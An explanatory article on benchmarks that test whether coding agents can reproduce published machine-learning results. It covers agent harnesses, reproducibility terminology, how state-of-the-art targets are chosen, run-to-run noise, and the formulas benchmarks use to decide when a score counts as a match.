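# Testing whether coding agents can reproduce state-of-the-art machine-learning results

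## What a coding agent is asked to do when it reproduces a result

Most machine-learning papers propose a way of training a model, test it on data that other researchers also use, and report a number for how well it did. If that number beats every earlier one, researchers call it the state of the art (SOTA). Since 2024, several research groups have tested whether coding agents can arrive at the same number. Coding agents are language models that write code, run it, read the output and try again without a person stepping in. "Reproducing a result" can mean anything from running a paper's original software to inventing a different method that does equally well, and these tasks require very different abilities.

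### The parts of a result

Suppose a group of plant scientists publishes a method for recognising diseases in tomato leaves. Their dataset is 10,000 photographs, each labelled by a botanist as healthy or as showing one of nine diseases. They set aside 2,000 photographs as a test set and train a model on the other 8,000, the training set. Their new idea, the method, is to cut a patch out of one training photograph and paste it into another, so that the model cannot rely on a single telltale spot. The trained model labels 1,820 of the 2,000 test photographs correctly. The metric is accuracy, the share of correct labels, and the score is 91.0%. The best earlier method, the baseline, scored 88.0%.

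The number means little without the other parts. A score of 91% would be a different result on different photographs, or under a metric that gives rare diseases more weight. People who catalogue results therefore store the parts together. *A Position Paper on the Automatic Generation of Machine Learning Leaderboards* (Timmer, Wan and Hou, 2025) describes records of task, dataset, metric and score. Some collections also include the method. A leaderboard is a table of such records from comparable experiments. *NatureBench* (2026), which turns papers from the Nature family of journals into tasks for agents, uses similar notation, T = (A, D, M, S, B). For the leaf paper, A is patch-pasting, D is the photographs, M is accuracy, S is 91.0% and B is 88.0%.

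The split into training and test data carries a lot of weight. "Machine learning turns on one simple trick", writes Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, and the trick is this split. A model that had already seen the test photographs could simply have stored their labels. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the measured error of a model f on a test set D as

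$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x_i, y_i)\in D} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

where x is a photograph, y its correct label, and ℓ equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For the leaf model that gives 180/2,000, or 0.09. What a farmer cares about is the error on leaves nobody has photographed yet. The measured error is a fair estimate of it, on Freiesleben and Zezulka's account, if the test data had no influence on the model, if the test examples are independent draws from the same population, and if there are enough of them. An agent puts the condition about influence under particular strain. If it can open the file of test labels, it can score 100% and learn nothing about leaves.

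### The agent and its harness

A language model on its own only produces text. To run an experiment, it needs software around it, called the harness, which supplies its tools, instructions, time limit and computing budget. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the harness works in OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness runs the requested tool, adds the output to the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final message.

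For the leaf paper, the opening prompt might contain the task and the location of the photographs. The model requests a list of the files, then writes a training script and requests a run. The run returns an error message about a missing library, so the model requests the installation and runs the script again. It gets 84% on some training photographs it had held back for checking, and changes the settings. Each step adds text to the prompt, and every model has a limit on how much text it can take in at once. When the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. What that version keeps can matter a good deal on a training job that lasts many hours.

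Some authors say "scaffold" where others say "harness", and *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reports that neither the word nor the boundary of what it covers is settled. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the agent harness from the evaluation harness, which is the software that hands out the tasks, records what happens and grades it. It also points out that anyone who tests "an agent" tests the model and the harness together. This matters because, according to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), an update to the harness can change which tools the agent has, or when its loop stops, while the model stays the same. Even when nothing has changed, the agent can behave differently from one attempt to the next, so a single pass or failure is weak evidence.

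### Repeat, reproduce, replicate

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, awards badges to papers whose results other people have confirmed, and for this it needed definitions. They turn on the word "artifact", a digital object that the authors made for the study or that the experiment generated, such as code, input data or raw output. The current wording dates from ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020):

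- **Repeatability:** the same team can reliably get its own result again with the same setup.
- **Reproducibility:** an independent group can get the same result using the authors' own artifacts.
- **Replicability:** an independent group can get the same result using artifacts it develops completely independently.

If the plant scientists run their script again and get 91.0%, they have repeated their result. Someone else who downloads the script and the photographs and gets 91.0% has reproduced it. Someone else who works only from the idea, uses new code and new photographs, and gets the same result has replicated it. Under Version 1.0 of ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging*, two results count as the same if they agree within a tolerance that suits the type of experiment and any difference is too small to change the paper's main claims.

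Authors do not always stick to these meanings. ACM itself used "reproduced" and "replicated" the other way round until 2020, when it swapped them on the advice of a standards body, so older computing papers may use the two words with their meanings reversed. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a "bewildering range" of related terms. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) sorted 101 papers on the subject and found that the same few words were used for eight different concerns. The largest group, about a fifth of the papers, dealt with how to tell which of two competing models is better.

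Tests of coding agents also use these terms inconsistently. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) has agents write all the code themselves and calls this replication, roughly as ACM would. It uses "reproduce" for the later step of running the agent's finished code on a fresh machine. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses "reproduce" throughout, even for papers with no released code. An agent that writes its own code but trains a model on the plant scientists' photographs fits neither ACM definition, because the photographs are also an artifact. The files an agent was given are therefore a safer guide to its task than the verb used to describe it.

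### Five kinds of test

The table sorts the tests by how much the agent must supply, using the leaf paper as an example. "Weights" are the numbers in a model that training sets. Anyone who has them can label a photograph without training anything.

| Kind of test | What the agent receives | What the agent must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Paper, code, photographs, weights | A working installation and the right commands |
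| Retrain | Paper, code, photographs | A working installation and a full training run |
| Reimplement | Paper, photographs | The code for patch-pasting, and the training run |
| Hidden method | The problem, labelled training photographs, unlabelled test photographs, the metric | A method of its own, the code and the training run |
| Improve on the contribution | The problem and working code without patch-pasting | A new idea that does better than patch-pasting under the same conditions |

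A rerun withholds almost nothing from the agent, though test builders can make it harder by leaving out the installation instructions, as *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) does at its hardest level. A pass shows that the agent can get a stranger's software working, which is harder than it sounds because authors forget to state library versions and old libraries fail to run on new hardware. It also shows that the authors' files produce the reported number. It is very weak evidence that the agent understood the method, since running a script doesn't require reading the paper.

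When the weights are missing, the agent has to train the model again. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the photographs, so the score varies between runs, and neither 90.6% nor 91.3% would be surprising. A retrained model that scores close to the published 91.0% is better evidence for the paper than a rerun of the original weights, because the whole training procedure has now worked twice and the published figure seems less likely to come from one lucky set of weights. A close score also shows that the agent can manage a long computation and follow someone else's settings.

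Reimplementing a result means writing the code from the paper's text. The agent has to do this when the authors never released their code, as in the hardest of RECLAIM's three tiers, or when the test builders forbid the agent to look at it, as in PaperBench. If the plant scientists didn't say how big the patch is or whether every photograph gets one, the agent has to guess. A pass shows that the agent can turn a description into working software, and that the description was complete enough to allow it. A failure is harder to interpret, because the fault may lie with the paper. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long effort by a human researcher who tried to reproduce 255 papers without using the authors' code and succeeded with 162. They also describe AutoExperiment, which requires only partial reimplementation. It deletes up to five functions from working code, and the agent has to rewrite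 them.

In a hidden-method test, the agent does not get the paper, so it never reads about patch-pasting, although the idea may have been in the model's training data. The agent chooses its own method and submits predictions for the 2,000 test photographs, and a grading program compares the predictions with labels the agent cannot see. *AIRS-Bench* (2026) and NatureBench both take this form. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), which runs its experiments on AIRS-Bench, describes the agent's job there as writing code that trains a model and produces a file of predictions.

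Suppose the agent fine-tunes a much larger pretrained image model on leaf images and passes with a score of 92%. This shows that the agent can choose and build something competitive with what specialists published, which is a useful ability. But the plant scientists claimed that patch-pasting adds three points to an otherwise similar model, and the agent has not tested that claim.

A test of improvement closes this gap by keeping everything else fixed. The agent gets the plant scientists' training code with patch-pasting removed, and it may change only that step. The network, the 8,000 photographs and the training time stay the same. If it now reaches 92%, the extra point probably comes from its idea, since the only other possible source is chance. NatureBench's comparison of earlier benchmarks classifies MLS-Bench, a set of 140 machine-learning research problems measured against human methods,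 as method invention. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) withholds a finding instead of a method. Its agents have to run their own experiments and reach a conclusion that researchers have already established.

The table is not ordered by difficulty. A hidden-method task with a weak published score could well be easier than rerunning tangled, eight-year-old code. Some tests also don't fit into a single row. EXP-Bench, for example, withholds the paper but gives the agent a research question, a rough description of the method and some starter code.

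### Why people build these tests

One reason to have agents reproduce results is that published research needs checking. Siegel and colleagues reviewed the results of a 2022 challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce machine-learning papers, and found that only 18 of the 28 papers with code and data were completely reproducible. In six cases, the volunteers could not fully reproduce the results even after talking to the authors. Checking takes expertise and time, and few people want to do it. An agent that could do it cheaply would let authors test their own work before publication and let conference organisers test submissions.

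The other reason is to find out how much of AI research AI can do. Nearly every new project involves rerunning earlier work, if only to get a baseline, so Siegel and colleagues regard it as a necessary step towards agents that do original research. Starace and colleagues, at OpenAI, propose PaperBench as a measure of autonomy for the safety policies in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set out which dangerous abilities they watch for in their models. An agent that can rebuild recent research unaided might speed up the development of AI.

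These aims call for different test designs. Grading an agent fairly is easier when every task is known to be possible, so Siegel and colleagues kept only papers whose code they had managed to run themselves. But an agent that checks the literature will eventually meet a paper whose reported number cannot be reproduced, and it must correctly report this. A test made up entirely of sound papers does not measure that ability. Hidden-method tests do not measure checking the literature at all, because an agent can pass them without trying the published method.

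Human volunteers were holding reproducibility challenges by 2018, well before agents could take part. SUPER, released in 2024, tests whether agents can set up and run experiments from machine-learning and language-processing papers, as *AstaBench* (2025) describes it. CORE-Bench followed in September 2024, and *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) counts it among the first benchmarks to have agents carry out computational reproduction from start to finish. In April 2025 OpenAI released PaperBench, which withholds the authors' code. In February 2026 Meta published AIRS-Bench, which withholds the method as well, and FIRE-Bench appeared the same month. NatureBench applied the hidden-method format to the natural sciences in June 2026. In September 2026 RECLAIM, from the University of Illinois and its supercomputing centre, returned to using papers as their authors had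 left them, some with everything released and some with no code.

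## Where a state-of-the-art figure comes from and how far it can be trusted

Most tests of coding agents need a published number as a target. No one certifies that a figure such as the plant scientists' 91.0% is the state of the art. Whether it can be called that depends on whether somebody has collected the competing results in one place and whether those results measure the same thing.

### Leaderboards and the closure of Papers with Code

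For years, researchers usually looked up state-of-the-art figures on Papers with Code, a free website that Meta owned. It sorted results by task, dataset and metric, and each leaderboard showed which paper held the top score and linked to the code. Robert Stojnic, one of the site's creators, counted more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards, according to Coursera's *papers with code*.

Meta shut down Papers with Code in July 2025. CodeSOTA's *Papers With Code alternative* (2026), published by a site intended to replace it, reports that the old address now leads to a list of trending papers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. A frozen copy of the data survives, but nobody updates the leaderboards. In *Reviving Papers with Code*, a Hugging Face engineer who posts as nielz_r describes an attempt to rebuild them. AI agents read the papers and fill in the tables, and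 the engineer checks the results. So far the new tables cover only prominent papers that the engineer already knew to be state of the art, so they won't include records from overlooked papers.

Luck also helps decide who is at the top of a leaderboard. Suppose ten groups submit methods for the leaf photographs, and all ten are equally good, with a long-run accuracy of 90.0%. Each score varies from one training run to the next with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of ten lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean:

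$$E[\text{best of ten}] \approx 90.0 + 1.54 \times 0.5 \approx 90.8$$

The record is now 90.8%, but the group that set it would reach that score again in only about one run in sixteen. A single paper can inflate its result in the same way if a group trains its model several times and reports the best run.

Reporting the best of several runs instead of the average can raise a score considerably. *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coding agents on seven machine-learning tasks, with one graphics card and 40 to 120 minutes for each task, and ran every agent five times per task. On one image-classification task, for which the paper cites a published accuracy of 62.7%, the agent built on Alibaba's Qwen 3.6+ averaged 56.1% but reached 64.5% on its best run. Two other agents also averaged below the published figure but beat it on their best run.

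### How AIRS-Bench picked its targets

*AIRS-Bench*, the hidden-method test from Meta, took its first list of tasks from the Papers with Code leaderboards. It kept datasets that anyone could obtain, that had separate training and test data, and that had a state-of-the-art result published between 2020 and 2025. The team then checked by hand that the cited paper reported the number and that the metric and data split were identical, and raised the target if they found a better score elsewhere. This left about 100 tasks from about 85 papers.

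Running agents on 100 tasks takes a lot of computing time, so the team cut the list to 20. A search algorithm looked for a subset that kept each agent's average score, the ranking of the agents, and the mix of subjects close to those of the full list. On a scale where 0 is the worst submission and 1 is the published score, the agents' averages on the chosen 20 differed from their averages on the full list by a mean of 0.004. But the search did not consider the quality of the published scores, so if some of the original 100 targets were weak, some of the 20 probably are too.

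The manual checks guard against copying errors and mismatched metrics, but they don't show that the result can be reproduced. Finding the right number was also hard. *AIRS-Bench* calls tracking the current state of the art "more challenging than ever" and attributes this to the growing number of papers, the cost of repeating experiments on large models, and the lack of a shared platform for results. The site that supplied the benchmark's first list had been gone for half a year by the time the benchmark came out.

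### Weak baselines

A paper claims progress by comparing its own score with a baseline's, and researchers have much more reason to work on their own. Every training method has hyperparameters, settings that someone must choose before training starts, such as how large a step the model takes after each mistake. The plant scientists might spend three months adjusting these settings for patch-pasting and copy the baseline's 88.0% from an older paper. If the baseline would have reached 90.5% with the same tuning, patch-pasting adds half a point rather than three.

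This has happened to whole lines of research. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017) tuned several popular language model designs with the same large-scale automatic search. The LSTM, a standard design from the 1990s that newer ones had supposedly overtaken, performed best and set new records on Penn Treebank and Wikitext-2, two commonly used text collections. According to the paper, there is little reason to think that only language modelling has this problem, but the same check would take far more computation in machine translation, where the datasets are much larger. Weak baselines presumably last longest in the areas where checking them takes the most computation.

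*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found something similar eight years later in small models that solve mathematics problems. The main baseline was R1-Distill 1.5B, which DeepSeek had trained on the written reasoning of a larger model. Several groups had trained it further by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and had reported clear gains. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested all these models on the same software and hardware, using the best settings for each. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with the standard deviation between runs. AIME is an American school competition with 30 problems a year, and MATH500 is a set of 500 problems.

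| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (baseline) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 84.2 ± 1.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |

The reported gains for Open-RS were 10 to 15% on AIME and two other tests. In the retest, neither the Open-RS models nor STILL-3 showed a statistically significant improvement over the baseline. FastCuRL did better on the 2024 AIME problems, but most of the gain did not carry over to the 2025 problems, which suggests that its developers had fitted it to a familiar test. Only DeepScaleR improved robustly on all the tests.

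The reported gains did hold up for models trained on the worked solutions of larger models. One, OpenThinker, solved 26.0% of the 2025 problems, against 7.3% for the model it started from. Hochlehnert and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which simple, well-tuned baselines beat months of supposed progress in three other areas of machine learning, so the problem is not limited to mathematics.

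A published score can be accurate even if the baseline was weak. An agent that retrains the leaf model should still get about 91%, but the claim that patch-pasting is responsible fails. In a hidden-method test, the target may therefore be easier to reach than "state of the art" suggests, since an old method with careful tuning might reach it.

### Seeds and hardware

A program generates its random numbers from a starting value called the seed. The seed affects the random choices in training and also which words a language model picks when it answers questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine trained models 20 times each, changing only the seed, and the scores varied by 5 to 15 percentage points. They varied most on small tests such as AIME, where one extra correct answer is worth 3.3 points.

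A little arithmetic shows how much of this to expect. If a model has probability $p_i$ of solving problem $i$ out of $n$, and the answers are independent, the standard deviation of its score from run to run is

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)}$$

For the baseline on AIME 2024, with 30 problems and an average of 28.7%, the standard deviation of a single run's score cannot exceed 8.3 points, the value it would take if all the problems were equally hard. The measured value is lower, at 4.8 points, because the model solves some problems nearly every time and others almost never. The difference between two single runs of this same model has a standard deviation of √2 × 4.8, or about 6.8 points. A developer who runs an old model once and a new model once, and finds a gain of six points, therefore has almost no evidence that the new model is better.

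Averaging over K runs divides the noise by √K, so ten runs reduce it from 4.8 to about 1.5. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for tests this small. DeepSeek averaged 64 runs for its own model, while the STILL-3 developers averaged only five. Extra runs don't remove the effect of which problems are on the test. The baseline drops from 28.7% to 22.3% when the 2025 test replaces the 2024 one.

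Hardware and evaluation software also affect scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters with different graphics cards, and one model's AIME 2024 score varied by up to 8 points, even after averaging over several seeds. Another model scored 22.2% under one evaluation program and 17.7% under a second. An agent could therefore copy a method perfectly, run it on a different machine, and miss the published score by several points.

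These experiments measure only the variation from testing finished models, and retraining adds more. But most test sets are much larger than 30 problems. In a test set of 2,000 leaf photographs, one photograph changes the score by 0.05 points, so a difference of several points would be hard to attribute to the seed.

### Old records and unequal conditions

A state-of-the-art figure is only the best result that someone found, and it may be old. Half of the 20 targets in *AIRS-Bench* date from 2023 or earlier. Even a recent date can mislead. The target for SVAMP, a collection of arithmetic word problems, is 94.2% and is dated 2026 because a journal published the paper reporting it that year. But GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, achieved that score with a special prompt. Models improved a lot in between, so 94.2% is very unlikely to be the best result achievable by 2026.

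Yet the same target is close to impossible for the agents. They had one graphics card for 24 hours, and the newest pretrained model the team had stored for them was from 2021. On average they did hardly better than the worst submission. We can learn little from that result about their skill as researchers, because GPT-4 came from a training run on a completely different scale.

Kampa and colleagues warn that their reference values do not come from comparable experiments, and they list the differences. Some of these differences appear below, beside the best average that any agent achieved.

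| Task | Published reference | Best agent average | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 62.7% | 69.0% | Reference from a 2019 paper |
| News classification | 90.5% | 93.2% | Reference from 2015, also trained from scratch on single characters |
| Forest type from map data | 96.9% | 97.2% | Agents had about 465,000 training examples, the reference about 310,000 |
| Drug-molecule screening (AUROC, higher is better) | 0.848 | 0.778 | Reference combines models with about 993 million parameters |
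| Electricity forecasting (error, lower is better) | 0.375 | 0.376 | Same data split and same length of history |

The agents narrowly beat the forest reference, but they had 50% more training data, which could easily be worth 0.3 points. They fell well short of the molecule reference, but the record holder is roughly 30,000 times the size of the simple model they started from, and they had only an hour. On the forecasting task, where the conditions are closest, the result is nearly a tie. Kampa and colleagues describe the references as an "aspirational upper bound", which is a little odd given that agents beat four of the six on average. The sixth reference is for a language-modelling task. A seventh task, labelling the pixels of photographs, has no reference because the researchers found no published result at a comparable image size.

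Only the molecule task has a public leaderboard that is still maintained. For the others, Kampa and colleagues had to search individual papers for a figure obtained under similar enough conditions, which led them towards older work because the newest records tend to come from large pretrained models that the test's rules forbid. Anyone who builds a test like this has to choose between a current target and a fair one, and the result will often be neither current nor fair.

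Unequal conditions can also help the agent. *AIRS-Bench* reports four tasks on which an agent beat the published score, but on one of them, only the agent's model had been trained on the task's dataset.

### How often people succeed

People fail to reproduce papers often enough that an agent's failures should be compared with theirs. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) reports an attempt to reproduce 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without looking at the original code. Raff succeeded with 162 of them, or 63.5%.

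His standard was looser than matching a record score. A paper passed if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. If a paper claimed that its method was 700 times faster, he accepted a measurement of 300 times. If it ranked its method against others, at least 90% of the rankings had to match. As a last resort, he accepted a score within 10% of the published one. For the leaf paper, that cutoff would be about 82%, which is lower than the baseline. So 63.5% is the rate at which papers met this looser standard, and the rate at which a careful person matches a published score may well be a good deal lower.

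Raff also recorded 26 features of each paper to see which were associated with success. The year of publication made no difference, which suggests the problem is not new. Readability, which he defined by how many times he had to read a paper before he could write the code, was most strongly associated with success. He reproduced every paper that needed only one reading. He never reproduced one that needed a computing cluster, although he had access to clusters. Papers that stated their hyperparameters did better than papers that left them out. Success had no significant relationship with whether a paper's code had been released, but he never looked at the code, so this result doesn't show how much it would have helped.

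Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, and 1 of the 24 whose authors didn't. The most obvious explanation is that the authors supplied details missing from the papers. Raff also suggests that a reply may have made him try harder, and authors who reply may also write clearer papers. In a typical test, a coding agent can't write to authors for help.

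All these results come from one person, Raff. His success rate could be too high for an average paper, because many of the papers described well-known algorithms that he wanted for his own software library, and he could consult lecture notes for some of them. The rate could also be too low, because another person might succeed where he failed, or he might have succeeded with more time. His longest successful attempt took four and a half years on and off, and if he had stopped counting a year earlier, he might have called that paper irreproducible.

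### What a failed attempt can be blamed on

If an agent reimplements patch-pasting and gets 87% instead of the reported 91.0%, the agent may have made a mistake, or the paper may leave out the size of the patch. The plant scientists may have reported their luckiest run, or a different version of a software library may have changed the result. The 91.0% may also be wrong, but Raff rarely suspected wrong results in the papers he couldn't reproduce. He mostly blamed unclear descriptions, missing steps and hyperparameters, and mathematics he had to rederive. These were impressions, as he had kept no record of the reasons at the time.

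Further experiments can show which of these explanations for the 87% score is right. If the paper's own code gives about 91% over several seeds on the agent's machine, the published number is sound, and the problem is in either the agent's work or the written description. If a person who follows the same description also gets 87%, the description is more likely to be the problem. If the paper's code averages 89.5% and reaches 91% only occasionally, the published score was lucky, and the agent was trying to match a number that the method does not normally produce.

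Missing files cannot explain every failure either. Salunkhe and colleagues cite studies that trace human failures to missing code, missing data and vague descriptions, and only 20 of the 100 papers in their own test gave enough information to tell how much computing the experiment needed. But they also checked that one group of papers came with everything a rerun required, and every agent still failed on most of those papers, so the agents must be partly to blame.

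In a hidden-method test, a low score may only mean that the agent chose a poor method or that the target came from a much larger model. Raff asks readers not to judge any paper by a single failed attempt, including his own, and he did not name the 93 papers.

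## When a score counts as a match

Suppose an agent retrains the leaf model and gets 90.4%, where the plant scientists reported 91.0%. Whether this counts as a match depends on the rule the test's designers chose, and these rules differ a lot between tests.

The simplest rule limits the percentage difference between the new and published numbers. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) labels a result "Reproduced" if it is within 5% of the published number, "Close" if it is 5 to 10% off, and "Not reproduced" if it is further off. Against the published accuracy of 91.0%, a score of 90.4% is 0.7% off and passes. But the baseline's 88.0% is only 3.3% off, so an agent could leave out patch-pasting and still pass. If the plant scientists had reported error rates instead, the baseline's 12.0% would be 33% off the published 9.0% and would fail. The percentage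 is undefined when the published value is zero, so in that case the new value must be zero too, apart from rounding.

Siegel and colleagues let the results themselves set the tolerance. They ran each paper's code three times and calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further run should fall 95% of the time. For n runs with mean x̄ and standard deviation s, the usual formula is

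$$\bar{x} \pm t_{n-1}\, s\,\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{n}}$$

With only three runs, the factor t is 4.30, so the interval extends about five standard deviations each way. If the leaf code gave 90.6%, 91.0% and 91.3%, anything from 89.2% to 92.7% would pass, and the baseline would fail. Only 17 of the benchmark's 181 questions had answers that varied between runs. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a later study of the same benchmark, saves some computing time by first comparing the new number with the paper's after rounding. It requires two more runs and an interval only if the two numbers differ.

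### The relative gap

*NatureBench* needs a rule that works for 81 different primary metrics, some of which are better when higher and some when lower. For each dataset in a task it calculates a relative gap:

$$g = \text{dir} \times \frac{m - m_{\text{sota}}}{|m_{\text{sota}}|}$$

m is the agent's score and m_sota is the published score. The factor dir is +1 if higher scores are better and −1 if lower scores are better, so a positive g always means the agent did better. If the published error is 0.40 and the agent's is 0.36, then g = −1 × (−0.04)/0.40 = 0.10. The units cancel, so gaps from different metrics can be averaged together. A task with several datasets gets the mean of their gaps, and a dataset without a valid submission gets a gap of −1.

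An agent matches the published result if g is at least 0 and surpasses it if g is above 0.1. *NatureBench* also ran a check in which agents received the paper and had to follow its method. There, a g of −0.05 or better counted as a successful reproduction. For the leaf paper, an agent needs at least 91.0% to match the result, more than 100.1% to surpass it, and at least 86.5% to reproduce it. Surpassing it is therefore impossible, since no agent can get more than 100% of the photographs right, and the baseline's score would count as a successful reproduction.

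The impossible threshold is not a quirk of the leaf example. If a metric cannot exceed 1, the largest possible gap is

$$g_{\max} = \frac{1 - m_{\text{sota}}}{m_{\text{sota}}}$$

An agent surpasses a published score, m_sota, when its relative gap is above 0.1. A perfect score of 1 has a gap of (1 − m_sota)/m_sota, which is above 0.1 only if m_sota is below 1/1.1, or about 0.909. One real task, predicting the products of chemical reactions, has a published accuracy of 0.908, so an agent would have to get 99.9% of the reactions right to surpass it. The same paper reports 0.887 for a strong older type of model, which has a gap of −0.023 and would count as a successful reproduction. A low surpass rate on tasks like this is weak evidence of how capable the agents are. The limit applies to each dataset separately, so a large gain on one dataset can still lift a task's average gap above 0.1.

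Error metrics, where lower is better, cause a problem in the other direction, because a perfect score gives g = 1 but g has no lower limit. An agent with an error of 0.10 has a gap of −4 if the published error is 0.02, and −99 if it is 0.001. If an agent exactly matched the published score on 89 tasks and had a gap of −99 on the last one, its mean would be −1.1, which is worse than if it had submitted nothing.

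The reported averages show this distortion. Claude Opus 4.7 has a median gap of −0.007 and a mean of −4.54. The older Claude Opus 4.6 matched fewer published scores and has a worse median, −0.061, but its mean is better, at −2.02. Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a mean of −10.88 on the tasks where it made a valid submission. Counting each task without one as −1 improves the mean to −10.11. *NatureBench* checked the extreme cases, found no faulty tasks, and treats the match and surpass rates as its main results, with the median as a supplement. This seems right, because the mean mostly reflects a few tasks with tiny published errors.

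### A logarithmic scale

*AIRS-Bench* measures the distance to the best possible score, s_opt, which is 1 for accuracy and 0 for an error. It first transforms every score s:

$$\varphi(s) = -\log_{10}|s - s_{\text{opt}}|$$

An accuracy of 0.9 becomes 1, 0.99 becomes 2, and 0.999 becomes 3. Getting from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore counts as much as getting from 0.99 to 0.999, because each step removes nine tenths of the remaining errors. The benchmark then places the agent on a scale from 0, for the worst score that any agent got in any run (s_min), to 1, for the published score:

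$$NS = \frac{\varphi(s) - \varphi(s_{\min})}{\varphi(s_{\text{sota}}) - \varphi(s_{\min})}$$

Anything above 1 beats the published score.

On one of its tasks, which is to classify how two sentences are related, the published accuracy is 0.905 and the best agent run reached 0.931. Assume that the worst run got 0.57. The three transformed scores are then:

- **Worst run:** φ(0.57) = −log₁₀(0.43) = 0.367
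- **Published:** φ(0.905) = −log₁₀(0.095) = 1.022
- **Agent:** φ(0.931) = −log₁₀(0.069) = 1.161

The normalised score is (1.161 − 0.367)/(1.022 − 0.367), or about 1.21. The table compares it with other ways of scoring the same result.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative gap on accuracy | 0.026/0.905 | 0.029 | Match, but no surpass |
| Relative gap on error rate | 0.026/0.095 | 0.27 | Surpass |
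| Normalised score, logarithmic | 0.794/0.655 | 1.21 | Beats the published score |
| Normalised score, linear | 0.361/0.335 | 1.08 | Beats the published score |

The agent made 27% fewer mistakes than the published model, a sizeable improvement that looks negligible as a difference in accuracy. The logarithmic score shows the improvement better, but it depends on the worst run. If that run had an accuracy of 0.80 instead of 0.57, the agent's accuracy of 0.931 would give a score of 1.43. If it had an accuracy of 0.10, the score would be only 1.14. Adding one very weak agent to the comparison can therefore change every other agent's score. A perfect submission has no finite score, since the logarithm of zero is infinite.

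The choice of scale also affects which tasks look hard. On one task, predicting a property of molecules, the agents averaged 0.68 on the linear scale, or about two thirds of the way to the published result, but only 0.32 on the logarithmic scale. This task is the easiest of the 20 on the linear scale and the fifth easiest on the logarithmic one.

### Noise and the width of a tolerance

Both formulas treat the two scores as exact. But a test set is a sample, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. For a model with a true accuracy of p, tested on n independent examples, the standard error of the score is

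$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the leaf model, with p = 0.91 and n = 2,000, the standard error is 0.64 percentage points, so the 91.0% score is compatible with a true accuracy between about 89.7% and 92.3%. The test set for SVAMP, the collection of arithmetic problems, has only 300 items, so the published 94.2% has a larger standard error of 1.35 points.

Whether a lead could be due to chance depends partly on the size of the test set. If 0.905 and 0.931 came from independent tests with 300 examples each, the difference would have a standard error of 2.2 points, and a lead of 2.6 points could easily be chance. With 5,000 examples each, the standard error would be 0.55 points, and a lead that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. The relative gap is 0.029 in both cases. When two models answer the same examples, they tend to fail on the same hard ones, so a paired comparison usually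 has less noise than this. But it requires the published model's answer to every example, and a leaderboard lists only the overall score.

When an agent reproduces a method, however, it tests on the same photographs as the plant scientists, so an easy or hard set affects both scores in much the same way. Most of the remaining noise comes from the random choices in training. If these give a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between one published run and one new run has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.5, or about 0.7 points. A tolerance of ±1.4 points would then accept about 95% of correct retrainings and still reject the baseline.

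A fixed 5% tolerance is about three times too wide for the leaf paper, but it would be far too narrow for some small tests. The mathematics model that Hochlehnert and colleagues retested scored 28.7% on 30 competition problems, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. Five per cent of 28.7 is 1.4 points, so rerunning the unchanged model would often give a score outside the tolerance.

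Requiring at least the published score is also too strict for a reproduction, since a perfect retraining falls short about half the time, and more often if the published run was lucky. *NatureBench* avoids this by accepting gaps down to −0.05. On 16 tasks, two models both reproduced the paper by that standard. Their gaps had a median of −0.0026, and 90% were within 0.031 of zero. This is fairly good evidence that the published scores on those tasks are attainable, though the threshold excluded any larger shortfalls from this group. Even a well-chosen tolerance doesn't explain why runs fail. Salunkhe and colleagues had 76 runs that followed the method faithfully but missed the tolerance, and they could not separate the agents' errors from variation in seeds and hardware.

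### Agents vary from run to run

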